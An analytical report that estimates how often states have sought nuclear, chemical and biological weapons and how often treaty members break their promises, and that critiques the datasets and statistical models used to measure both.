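They found that 41 leaders in 16 countries had pursued nuclear weapons, and they classify 29 of them as former rebels. In the 1980s, countries led by former rebels were pursuing nuclear weapons in 8.4 per cent of the years observed, compared with 2.2 per cent for countries under other leaders. In their model, with other traits held equal, a former rebel has about a 25 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and any other leader about 4 per cent, a ratio of 6.4. Both chances are far higher than Miller's rates, partly because they include years in which an existing programme continued.

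The 41 leaders are not independent cases. Seven of them governed France between 1954 and 1959, and another seven governed Yugoslavia, six of them for about a year each in the 1980s. All 14 count as former rebels, because the generation that had resisted the German occupation later ran both countries. Most of them inherited a programme from a predecessor. Fuhrmann and Horowitz accounted for this by entering each leader only once and allowing for similarities among leaders of the same country. The odds ratio fell from about 8 to about 4 but remained statistically significant. The effect also held when they compared leaders within the same country, so it doesn't come only from troubled countries producing more rebels.

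Way and Weeks found that dictatorships centred on one person were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Yukawa found that leaders educated in Western countries were generally less likely to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

### Causes that change over time

All these estimates assume that a rival or an ally mattered as much in 1990 as in 1950. Kaplow (2024) tested that assumption in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*. He fitted models to a limited window of years, checked how well they predicted programmes in other periods, then moved the window along and repeated the test. If the causes had stayed the same, a model fitted to one period should do about as well in another. Kaplow concludes that the causes have shifted. He had reason to expect this because nuclear technology has become easier to get, the strategic environment has changed, and the NPT and its inspections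 did not exist when the first programmes began.

The shift matters because nearly all the evidence about programme starts comes from the Cold War. The Singh and Way dates used earlier show no start after 1985, and the later version that Miller uses adds only one, Syria in 2000. The models are therefore based on almost no direct evidence about what would lead a state to start a programme today. Some analysts expect proliferation to speed up after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Miller (2024) reviews their arguments and concludes that these analysts partly overestimate the risk.

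### From averages to one state

Taken at face value, the estimates for these traits imply that they can greatly change a state's chance of starting a programme. Miller's raw rate for countries with a reactor built or under construction is roughly 0.5 per cent a year. For a state with that chance, Fuhrmann and Horowitz's odds ratio of 8 for a leader who was once a rebel would raise it to about 4 per cent a year, while their estimate for a defence pact with a superpower would lower it to about 0.1 per cent. If these conditions lasted ten years, the chance of a start over the decade would be about 5 per cent for the original state, 33 per cent under the former rebel and 1 per cent with the pact.

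Some of the strongest predictors are less useful for comparing capable states than this suggests, because researchers estimated them across all countries. Industrial capacity, for example, hardly distinguishes Germany from Japan, though it does distinguish both from Chad. Almost every state with an enrichment plant already has the industry, so an analyst who starts from the rate at which those states seek nuclear weapons has already counted most of that effect.

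Estimated effects also vary between studies. Singh and Way's estimate implies that a long-running rivalry increases the chance of acquiring a bomb eightfold. In one of Fuhrmann and Horowitz's models, a rivalry roughly doubles the odds of pursuing one, but the effect isn't statistically significant. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a tally of 13 studies of whether the treaty is associated with less proliferation. Six found that it is, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

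Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that, given one randomly chosen observation with a weapons programme and one without, their model ranks the first as more likely to have a programme 97 per cent of the time. But they calculated that score on the same leaders they used to fit the model. The model also includes a count of the years a leader has gone without pursuing weapons. That count stays at zero while a programme is running, so part of the score probably comes from programmes that already existed. And a model can rank cases well even if its probabilities are far too high or too low. West Germany had no weapons programme in 1974, but the model put the chance of one at 28 per cent, and at 76 per cent had a former rebel been in charge.

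A harder test is to fit the model to some of the cases and see how well it predicts the rest. The political scientist Mark Bell did this in 2016 with 31 traits that earlier studies had used. According to *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023), his models predicted the remaining cases poorly, doing little better than an extremely simple model, and no trait consistently explained or predicted proliferation.

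Solingen and Malnight, who favour detailed comparison of cases, partly blame poor measurement. Many studies use a country's trade as a share of its economy to judge whether its leaders want to join the world economy. South Korea's leaders chose that course in 1964, when the country still traded very little. A trait can therefore matter even if the available measure predicts nothing.

Coles and colleagues had more success with a model that combined technical and social factors, which reproduced the historical record better than either kind of factor did alone. But experts at their laboratory helped set the model's probabilities, presumably knowing which countries had sought the bomb. *Predicting Proliferation* (Kaplow and Gartzke 2016) argues that most earlier studies were designed to explain proliferation rather than predict it. Kaplow and Gartzke tried to identify the conditions that turn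 latent capability into a weapons programme, and judged each theory by how well it predicts cases outside the data used to fit it.

An analyst can still use these traits to make modest adjustments to a base rate. A hostile neighbour and the lack of a nuclear ally are good reasons to put a state above the average for its class. Because the models predict new cases poorly, doubling or tripling the rate is easier to defend than multiplying it by eight.

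## How many states have sought chemical or biological weapons?

The two main lists of chemical weapons programmes differ by a factor of more than two, whereas scholars' lists of nuclear weapons programmes differ by only a few states. *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Horowitz and Narang, 2014) names 49 states that pursued or possessed chemical weapons between 1945 and 2000. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021), a doctoral dissertation, re-examined the same countries one at a time and found 21 such states between 1946 and 2010.

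| What the states did | Horowitz and Narang, 1945–2000 | Poor Toulabi, 1946–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued chemical weapons | 33 | 17 |
| Possessed chemical weapons | 31 | 18 |
| Did either | 49 | 21 |
| Did either after 1945 | 42 | 21 |
| Pursued biological weapons | 16 | 10 |
| Possessed biological weapons | 11 | 6 |
| Did either | 21 | 11 or 12 |
| Did either after 1945 | 19 | 11 or 12 |

A state that already had weapons when the data begin, such as the United States, usually appears only as a possessor, while one that built an arsenal later appears as both a pursuer and a possessor. The "either" rows count each country once. The uncertain twelfth biological case is China. Poor Toulabi marks its status as unknown, but his totals of ten and six seem to include it.

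Seven states, including Greece, Hungary and Spain, are on Horowitz and Narang's chemical weapons list only because they had weapons in 1945, a year that Poor Toulabi leaves out. Without those seven, the list has 42 states, including all 21 of Poor Toulabi's. The 21 states that only Horowitz and Narang count include Brazil, Sweden, Pakistan and Taiwan. For biological weapons, Poor Toulabi drops nine of Horowitz and Narang's 19 post-war states and adds Canada and Israel.

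### Why the counts differ

Horowitz and Narang wanted to test whether states treat chemical and biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap substitute for nuclear ones. They needed to know when each country had pursued or possessed each weapon, and took most of these dates from existing lists from government offices and research institutes. Where sources disagreed, they preferred American government data because it "presumably reflects intelligence sources". Poor Toulabi objects that they never defined pursuit or possession and justified each coding only by listing the sources they had consulted.

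Without definitions, it is easy to confuse having a chemical industry with having chemical weapons. In 1989 William Burns, the head of the American arms control agency, told senators that about 20 states had a chemical industry large enough to make militarily significant amounts of lethal agents, but only five or six had stockpiles that large. Later that year Richard Clarke, an assistant secretary of state, told a conference in Canberra that 22 nations had chemical weapons in their inventories, ready for use. Over the next few days, he and his deputy told reporters that the 22 were suspected of either having chemical weapons or being capable of having them.

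The definitions Poor Toulabi uses come from the two treaties that ban these weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which cover any toxic chemical or germ that a state holds for hostile purposes. He counts as a weapon any such agent combined with some means of releasing it, such as a missile or a poisoned shirt, and he excludes purely defensive work. Pursuit begins when leaders decide to start a programme aimed at producing weapons, and possession begins when they decide to produce and stockpile them. If nobody knows what the leaders decided, he accepts evidence of the activity itself. Possession ends when the state destroys its stockpile, or declares it and puts it under international supervision.

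These rules are loose enough to count Rhodesia, whose white-minority government ran a small programme in the 1970s that used farm and industrial chemicals to poison guerrillas' food and clothing. Poor Toulabi's list is shorter mainly because he found no good evidence for many of the programmes that Horowitz and Narang include.

Horowitz and Narang, for example, list Afghanistan as pursuing chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994, on the basis of two sources. One is a 1991 survey by Burck and Flowerree, who report that the main allegation was that the Afghan government had let Soviet forces store chemical weapons and use them against its opponents. They thought it highly unlikely that the government had any chemical weapons capability itself. The other source only notes that three earlier reports had mentioned Afghanistan. One classed it as a doubtful case, another described unproven allegations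 about Soviet troops, and the third included it in a chart.

Angola's entry, which runs from 1984 to 1993, also treats an allegation about a foreign army as a programme of the host government. Burck and Flowerree found little suspicion that Angola had a significant offensive capability of its own. They thought that if Angola was involved in chemical warfare at all, it had allowed Soviet or Cuban troops to use the weapons on its behalf.

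China did have chemical weapons, but researchers disagree about the dates. Horowitz and Narang say it had them until at least 2000, while Poor Toulabi says it had them until 1997. For the later years, Horowitz and Narang relied on four American government statements that China could quickly mobilise its chemical industry to make weapons, but any large industrial country could do that. A mistake like this doesn't change the number of states that ever had a programme, but it inflates the number that have one at any given time.

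Horowitz and Narang also list Iraq as a possessor until 2000. Yet they cite the final report of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

Many of the doubtful entries come from a table that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, published in 1993. OTA's staff only recorded which countries were named in earlier publications, which were American government reports and testimony, or articles that repeated them. OTA warned readers not to treat the table as authoritative. According to Poor Toulabi, Horowitz and Narang used it as their main or only source for eight chemical cases and four biological ones. Several of these cases are dated 1988 to 1993, although the table gives no dates for any country's activities. Horowitz and Narang sometimes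 note that a country listed on the basis of the OTA table could instead count as not pursuing weapons, but they still include such countries in their statistical tests.

Other reference works have the same weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *States Possessing, Pursuing or Capable of Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* lists capable states alongside states with weapons, with a warning that not all the listed states are actively seeking them. Our World in Data (2026) bases its dataset of chemical and biological activities partly on a 2008 list from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which Horowitz and Narang also used. When several datasets agree about a country, their entries may all come from one allegation.

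Poor Toulabi published a peer-reviewed version of his critique in *The myth of the “poor man's atomic bomb”* (2023). Horowitz and Narang do not appear to have replied to it.

Poor Toulabi's own list probably errs in the other direction, by missing programmes. When open sources conflict with a government claim that nobody can check, he goes with the open sources. He is therefore likely to record no programme for a state that kept its archives closed and never admitted inspectors. Taiwan may be such a case. In their 2025 article *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus note that many reports mention a possible Taiwanese biological programme in the 1970s and 1980s, but that none gives details. Poor Toulabi records no activity there, and acknowledges that for some countries he has no evidence of a programme, rather than evidence that there was none. He also started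 from Horowitz and Narang's list, so he was less likely to find a programme in a country that nobody had accused.

Some of his entries are uncertain. He cannot date the start of the chemical programmes in China, India, South Korea or Myanmar, and he doesn't know whether India's pursuit was before or after 1946. There are also small inconsistencies, such as 17 chemical pursuers in his text and 18 in a footnote.

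The true number of states that have sought chemical weapons since 1945 is therefore probably somewhat above 21 and unlikely to be near 42. For more than a dozen of Horowitz and Narang's cases, Poor Toulabi found that their sources conflicted, didn't match the dates they gave, or contained nothing that pointed to a programme.

### What a bad list does to research

Errors in these lists also affect research on why states seek weapons. In Horowitz and Narang's simplest model, a state with chemical weapons was about 38 times as likely to start pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year as a state without them. They also found that having nuclear weapons cut the chance of starting a chemical programme almost to zero, and took this as a sign that nuclear weapons had satisfied the demand for chemical ones. Poor Toulabi offers a simpler explanation, that every nuclear power in Horowitz and Narang's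 data already had chemical weapons when it acquired nuclear ones, so it could not start a first chemical programme afterwards.

He also found that Horowitz and Narang's published tables didn't match the data file behind their results, and that the file left out seven countries' programmes. In the original results, having chemical weapons made a state about 24 times as likely to start a biological programme. When he reran the model with the published tables, the figure rose to 165. The direction of the effect may be right, but the estimate changes too much when a few countries' entries change to be used for adjusting a base rate. With his own data, he found no support for the idea that states use chemical and biological weapons as substitutes for nuclear ones.

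Later research faces the same difficulty. Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues report in *Who Pursues the Bomb* (2024) that leaders who had studied in a Western country with nuclear weapons were more likely to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to seek chemical or biological ones. Errors in the list of states that sought each weapon would make this comparison less reliable.

Even on the shorter list, the same states tend to seek several kinds of weapon. All 11 of Poor Toulabi's confirmed biological cases also had chemical programmes, and at least 14 of his 21 chemical cases appear on lists of nuclear weapons programmes. A state that has sought one of these weapons is therefore more likely to have sought the others. Because of this overlap, adding the three rates would greatly overstate the share of states that have sought any of these weapons.

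### How many accusations held up

Since 1915, 44 countries have been suspected of pursuing biological weapons, according to Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif's introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection from the American nonprofit NTI. Of these, 23 had a programme or probably did, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one.

On those figures, 41 per cent of the suspected countries probably did nothing, and 48 per cent never started a programme. Comparing the two datasets gives similar results. Poor Toulabi excludes 21 of Horowitz and Narang's 42 post-war chemical states (50 per cent) and nine of their 19 biological states (47 per cent). He also notes that Seth Carus reached broadly similar findings in a separate survey of biological programmes, though the two differ on some countries.

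So later research could not confirm a programme in roughly half of the suspected states on these lists. The three percentages are not independent, because the researchers drew on many of the same countries and sources. Some of the dropped cases may have been real programmes that left no public evidence.

A publicly accused state is still much more likely than average to have a biological programme. On this record, 52 per cent of the states that came under suspicion had one, compared with about 12 per cent of all states (23 of about 190).

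The errors are also unevenly spread. Most of the states that Poor Toulabi removes are developing countries in the Middle East, Asia and Africa, while the two he adds to the biological list, Canada and Israel, are friendly to the United States. The US government supplied most of the original allegations, so an analyst might give somewhat less weight to its unsupported accusations against poor countries, and be less reassured when it has not accused an ally.

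### Out of how many capable states?

Without a marker like the enrichment plant, the simplest approach is to divide by all countries. Horowitz and Narang's statistical sample has 187, which gives these shares:

| Weapon | Horowitz and Narang, after 1945 | Poor Toulabi |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 22% | 11% |
| Biological | 10% | 6% |

Jo and Gartzke's 21 nuclear weapons programmes also come to 11 per cent of all countries. The periods differ slightly, but on the stricter count about as many states have sought chemical weapons as nuclear weapons, even though chemical weapons are far easier to make. If lack of ability were the main thing holding states back, we would expect many more to have sought chemical weapons. Cross and Carus argue that states have mostly avoided biological weapons because they have little military use, and that moral and legal norms mattered less. For chemical weapons,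 Poor Toulabi gives the treaty more credit, since several states ended their programmes when they joined it or during its negotiation.

Burns estimated that about 20 states had a large enough chemical industry in 1989. His five or six with a significant stockpile would be 25 to 30 per cent of these capable states. By Poor Toulabi's dates, at least ten states had chemical weapons that year, and up to 14 did if the four programmes with unknown start dates had begun by then. If all of them were among Burns's 20, the share would be 50 to 70 per cent. They probably weren't, because a state can run a small programme without a large chemical industry. Burns also counted only militarily significant stockpiles, while Poor Toulabi sets no minimum size.

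The CWC could provide a more systematic class, because it requires members to declare certain chemical plants every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects them. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) covers three groups of chemicals. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some peaceful uses but can serve as weapons or ingredients for them. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, including phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics. A state with Schedule 2 or 3 plants has relevant industrial experience, so these declarations would be a reasonable test of capability.

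The treaty's declaration rules also apply to plants that make more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, a web page for American companies. Counting states with such plants would include many that have no special ability to make weapons.

The rate would depend largely on the threshold for counting a state as capable. For illustration, if all 21 of Poor Toulabi's chemical states qualified, the rate would be 26 per cent in a class of 80 states and 53 per cent in a class of 40. Today's declarations are a poor guide to which states could have made chemical weapons in 1960. They also leave out Egypt, Israel and North Korea, which are on Poor Toulabi's list but have not joined the treaty.

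Vaccine production and high-containment laboratories, which are built for work on the most dangerous germs, aren't good tests of which states could have pursued biological weapons in the past. At least eight of Poor Toulabi's 11 biological programmes began before 1970, when few high-containment laboratories existed, and a programme like Rhodesia's didn't need a vaccine industry. Cross and Carus say that most biological programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. In an essay in the NTI collection, Yassif, Korol and Kane say that many more states have the latent capability to make biological weapons than have programmes, but they don't give a number.

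If a small team with ordinary laboratory equipment can make these weapons, most states are capable, and the rate among capable states can't be much above the 6 per cent for all countries. If only half of all countries were capable, and that half included every state with a programme, the rate would be about 12 per cent. For a country with a modern drug industry, either figure is a better starting point than one near the 60 per cent for states with enrichment or reprocessing plants.

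Most programmes were also far smaller than the term "weapon of mass destruction" suggests. The Soviet biological programme employed 65,000 people at its peak, the American one about 3,400 and Iraq's about 100. Cross and Carus say that only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale. Those two are about 1 per cent of the 187 states. This rate is more relevant than the 6 per cent rate to the risk of an attack that could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, because the 6 per cent rate also includes programmes designed for poisoning individual opponents.

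After 1945, an estimated 0.14 to 0.21 per cent of states that had not yet started a chemical weapons programme did so each year, close to the 0.2 per cent for nuclear programmes. This estimate divides the ten to 15 new chemical programmes in Poor Toulabi's data by the roughly 7,000 country-years in Horowitz and Narang's sample in which a state had not yet started one. The number of new programmes depends on whether South Africa's restart in 1981 and the four programmes with unknown start dates count. For biological weapons, seven dated starts give a rate of about 0.1 per cent a year.

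As with nuclear weapons, these averages are too high for recent decades. Poor Toulabi finds no state that first pursued chemical weapons after the 1980s. The last state to acquire biological weapons was Iraq in 1990, and it held them for only about a year.

### Which states have programmes now

In its April 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2025) says that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme. It also finds that North Korea is violating the BWC and has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The report raises concerns about Iran and China without saying that either has a programme. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the concern about China involves military research on biological agents and toxins with possible weapons uses.

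Two states would be about 1 per cent of the world's states, and four would be about 2 per cent. Cross and Carus count ten active programmes in the late 1970s, and say that today's number would be historically low even with Iran and China included. They note that the accusations against Egypt and Israel are old, and that no reliable reports show either programme continuing into this century. Poor Toulabi lists both programmes as still active in 2010. If he is right and neither has stopped since, the current figure could be as high as six, or about 3 per cent.

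The public evidence against Russia includes renovations at a military research institute near Moscow, a history of incomplete declarations and the large programme it inherited from the Soviet Union. The inherited programme is the strongest evidence, because the renovations could also serve defensive research. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and the State Department says Russia absorbed it instead of dismantling it.

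The finding on Iran is weaker. The State Department says that Iran has not given up its intention to research biological weapons, and that it could use its civilian and defensive work to produce them if its leaders asked. The department doesn't know whether Iran's leaders have ordered officials to keep that option open. Under Poor Toulabi's rules, Iran's activities would probably not count as a programme, because they have plausible peaceful purposes and there is no known decision to produce weapons. Horowitz and Narang, however, count Iran as pursuing biological weapons from 1981.

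Other governments also make accusations. In June 2026, a Russian general claimed that newly published American intelligence documents prove Ukraine broke the BWC, according to Feshchuk's story for the Russian state outlet Vesti, *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*. Russia is at war with Ukraine and has an obvious interest in making this claim. A researcher who counted every official accusation as evidence of pursuit would have to include Ukraine.

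Official findings on chemical weapons often concern treaty violations, which are not the same as weapons programmes. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports an American finding that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to meet their commitments under the CWC. A state can break the treaty by failing to declare an old programme, or by using ordinary riot control agents as weapons of war. The Arms Control Association describes a later American finding that Russia had repeatedly used riot control agents this way in Ukraine. Using tear gas on a battlefield breaks the treaty, but it doesn't prove that a state has a programme to make deadlier agents, because police forces around the world have tear gas.

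Syria is a different case, because the government that fell in December 2024 had built a chemical arsenal and used it. In October 2025 the OPCW's governing council adopted a decision on speeding up the destruction of any remaining chemical weapons there, and in February 2026 the OPCW (2026) was still reporting monthly on Syria's obligations. In March a UN official told the Security Council that inspectors had visited at least two sites that Syria might have been required to declare. Further visits were on hold because of conflict in the region, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Under Poor Toulabi's rules, Syria would remain a possessor until it had destroyed any remaining weapons or declared them and placed them under supervision, even if its new leaders do not want them.

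## How often do states break a promise not to build weapons?

About 5 per cent of the states that promised under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons have run a weapons programme after joining. For the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, the share is between 1 and 3 per cent, depending on which accusations one accepts. All three rates are low partly because most members never wanted the weapons or could not have built them.

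A government takes on a treaty's full obligations when it ratifies, often years after it signs. Libya signed the NPT in 1968, began a weapons programme in 1970 and ratified in 1975, so the first five years of its programme did not breach the treaty.

### The Nonproliferation Treaty

Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, counts 16 states that have had a nuclear weapons programme since the NPT opened for signature in 1968, leaving out the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. Nine of them were members during at least part of the programme. He updates Jo and Gartzke's dates by adding Libya and Syria. Matching those dates to the years in which states joined gives these nine:

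| State | Joined | Programme began | Basis for counting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | After joining | Inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Syria | 1969 | After joining | Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007 |
| Iran | 1970 | After joining | Secret nuclear work; Iran denies wanting a weapon |
| Romania | 1970 | After joining | Jo and Gartzke count a programme; Singh and Way count only exploration |
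| Yugoslavia | 1970 | After joining | As for Romania |
| Taiwan | 1970 | Before joining | Defence ministry's 1967 proposal; American pressure in the 1970s |
| Libya | 1975 | Before joining | Libya admitted it in 2003 |
| South Korea | 1975 | Before joining | President Park's 1971 order |
| North Korea | 1985 | Before joining | It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had 187 members in 2010, including the five recognised nuclear powers. Nine violators would be 5 per cent of the other 182. Excluding the contested cases of Iran, Syria, Romania and Yugoslavia leaves five violators, or 3 per cent. No more than six members have had programmes running at once. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

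Four of the nine already had a programme when they joined. The other five began six programmes as members, because Jo and Gartzke count two for Iran. Kaplow's data cover about 5,660 country-years of membership, so a member had about a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a programme in a given year.

Official findings by the IAEA instead concern whether states have declared their nuclear material and kept it in peaceful use, as their safeguards agreements require. Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* lists five states that the IAEA's board had found in breach of these agreements by 2006: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya and Iran. It adds that the board has never settled on a definition of non-compliance. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* counts eight cases by including Syria, South Korea and Egypt, and reports that most observers consider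 three of the eight less serious.

The eight cases differ in substance from the nine programmes. Taiwan and Yugoslavia had programmes but are not among the eight cases. Egypt is one of the eight, though neither main dataset records a weapons programme there after it joined the treaty. South Korea's case concerned laboratory experiments conducted after its 1970s programme had ended.

The breach rate would be far higher if it counted every broken rule. Members must bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months of joining. *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* (Kaplow 2015) reports that the average delay was nearly ten years, and that only 55 per cent of members had a comprehensive agreement in force in 1995. The other 45 per cent were in breach, except those that had joined too recently to be late. Most of that 45 per cent had little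 or no nuclear material to inspect.

Governments can also be slow to accuse a state of breaking its promise. In New Paradigms Forum's *Learning from the NPT Regime's Challenges*, a former American official recalls that the US arms control agency publicly assessed in 1991 that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. The United States did not formally declare Iran in violation until 2005, after a fight inside the government. Anyone counting only formal American declarations would have recorded Iran as compliant for those 14 years.

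Better inspection can raise the number of known violators even if no more states are cheating. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, therefore argue that exposing a violator should count as a success for the treaty. They consider North Korea a success because inspectors exposed its violations before it left the treaty. Iraq before 1991 was a failure by the same test, and a count of known violators made in 1990 would have missed it.

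### The biological and chemical treaties

The BWC has been in force since 1975 and has more than 185 members. It has no inspectorate, so proof of a breach has usually come from defectors or a change of government. Two cases are well documented. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975 but kept running the huge programme that Yeltsin later acknowledged. South Africa also ratified it in 1975, and its military later ran a small programme that developed poisons for assassinations, as testimony to the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission showed in 1998.

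Iraq is a borderline case. It signed the treaty in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after the Gulf War, so it built its biological weapons before the treaty bound it. It then hid the evidence from UN inspectors for several years. The other contested cases are North Korea, Iran and China, all named in the 2025 American compliance report. The report also names Russia, but that is the same case as the Soviet Union's.

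Such accusations are sometimes wrong. Libya, a BWC member, was suspected for years of having a biological weapons programme. After it agreed in 2003 to give up its other weapons, British and American experts found that the programme did not exist, as Poor Toulabi recounts.

The CWC came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. That attack broke an older ban on using chemical weapons, but not the CWC. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018, when Syria was bound by the CWC. Libya joined in 2004 and declared a stockpile, but after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government revealed mustard agent he had not declared.

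Whether Russia, Iran and Myanmar have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention is disputed. Western governments blame Russia for poisoning Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020 with nerve agents, but Russia denies both. The killing of Kim Jong-nam with a nerve agent in 2017 doesn't count as a North Korean breach, even if North Korea ordered it, because North Korea never joined the convention.

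| Treaty | Members covered by the ban | Well-documented violators | With contested cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 182 | 5 (3%) | 9 (5%) |
| BWC | more than 185 | 2 (1%) | 6 (3%) |
| CWC | 193 | 2 (1%) | 5 (3%) |

The three rates are not independent measurements of how often states cheat, because the same few states account for much of the table. Iran appears under all three treaties. Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and Russia (counting the Soviet Union) each appear in two of the three lists or have broken one treaty and stayed out of another. Russia is an exception under the NPT, which allows it nuclear weapons.

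### Members that could break the promise

Jamaica and Iran count equally among the 182 NPT members. Counting only states that could plausibly have built a bomb changes the rate of broken promises a great deal.

Of Fuhrmann and Tkach's 69 countries with research reactors, 61 joined the NPT without being recognised nuclear powers. All nine violators are among these 61, a rate of 15 per cent. Of their 31 countries with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, 23 joined on the same terms, and eight of those (35 per cent) sought weapons while members. Syria, the ninth violator, is not among the 31.

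No published count covers capable members with a serious rival, so the count here relies on judgment. While they were members, eight of the 23 had a hostile neighbour that they had fought or had good reason to expect to fight: Algeria, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea and Taiwan. Six of the eight, all but Algeria and Egypt, had weapons programmes in that time.

| Group of NPT members | States | Sought weapons while members | Share |
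|---|---|---|---|
| All except the recognised nuclear powers | 182 | 9 | 5% |
| Had a research reactor | 61 | 9 | 15% |
| Had an enrichment or reprocessing plant | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| Had such a plant and a hostile neighbour | 8 | 6 | 75% |

The last figure depends heavily on which states are counted as facing a dangerous rival. Japan and West Germany also faced one in the Soviet Union, though with American protection, and including them lowers the share to 60 per cent. Including every member of NATO and the Warsaw Pact among the 23 lowers it to about 40 per cent, even though Romania then counts as a seventh violator. Hindsight can also bias the count, because someone who knows that Libya wanted a bomb is more likely to remember its quarrel with Egypt. Like all the rates for plant owners, this one includes some states that built their plants to make weapons.

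These are lifetime shares. By 2010 the 23 states had spent a combined total of roughly 730 years as members and had begun five programmes in that time, so even in this group the chance of a new breach was a little under 1 per cent per state per year. That figure is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a capable member will start a programme next year, but the estimate should be higher if the state has a serious rival.

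The same calculation is not possible for the biological and chemical treaties, because there is no agreed list of capable states. But if 40 to 80 CWC members could make chemical weapons on a military scale, including all five states in the table, the treaty's rate would be 6 to 12 per cent rather than 3 per cent.

### Does the promise change anything?

A treaty can have a low breach rate without restraining anyone. Suppose that 20 of 185 states want a bomb, 15 of those 20 refuse to join a ban, and all the other states join. If the ban has no effect on what anyone does, five of its 170 members will violate it, a breach rate of only about 3 per cent.

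Something like this sorting did happen with the NPT. Seven of Kaplow's 16 states never ran a weapons programme while they were members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined after ending their programmes, and Sweden ended its programme around the time the treaty took effect. Five states are outside the treaty today, and South Sudan is the only one of them without nuclear weapons.

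CSIS divides treaty members into three groups. The first never wanted the bomb and joined gladly. The second wanted it but joined under pressure or for the benefits, then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions made a weapons programme too risky. The third joined under one government, and a later government regretted it. The treaty restrains only the second and third groups, but all members have reason to present themselves as belonging to the first, so we cannot tell from the data how many belong to each.

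Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, which CSIS describes. They estimated each country's likelihood of ratifying the NPT in a given year from its observable traits. They then matched years in which a country was a member with years in which a similar country was not, so that the two differed mainly in membership. They estimate that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. These figures include years when a country was continuing an existing programme, so they are not rates of new breaches.

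Matching can only balance states on traits that researchers can observe. Leaders hide a private wish for a bomb, which affects both whether their state joins the treaty and whether it starts a programme. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculate that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Smaller ones could still make the treaty's effect look larger than it is, so the sixfold gap is better evidence that the treaty has some effect than of how large that effect is.

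Individual cases also suggest that treaties do more than attract states that never wanted the weapons. Secret Japanese commissions studied nuclear weapons into the early 1970s, and Japan ratified the NPT only in 1976. According to Kaplow, a Japanese defence study of 1994–95 rejected the bomb partly because of the damage a breakdown of the treaty system would do. The CWC offers stronger evidence, because India, South Korea and the United States all joined it with chemical arsenals and then destroyed them. They might have given up the weapons anyway, but they had once wanted them.

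A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative finds that the NPT and its related agreements discourage states from starting a nuclear weapons programme, but make states that already have one less likely to give it up. Libya fits this pattern, since it kept its programme for 28 years after ratifying the treaty. South Korea and Taiwan are exceptions, but both depended on the United States, which pressed them to stop.

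Breaking the promise does not reliably bring harsher punishment either. Kaplow found that, among states with nuclear weapons programmes, those that had joined more related agreements were less likely to face sanctions or planned attacks on their nuclear sites, perhaps because other governments found them less threatening.

### Whether one breach leads to another

Many states want to keep the promise only if others do. When the UN asked governments in 1962 on what terms they would give up nuclear weapons, most of the 62 that replied said their neighbours would have to do the same. Kaplow therefore expected members to watch the treaty's record and cheat more often when that record got worse.

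Kaplow measured that record as the change in the number of violators over three years. In his models, each additional violator over that period roughly doubled the odds that a given member was pursuing nuclear weapons. The link disappeared when fewer than about a quarter of members had accepted full inspections, which makes sense if a clean record means little when few members are fully inspected. The version he published in 2022 reports the same main finding.

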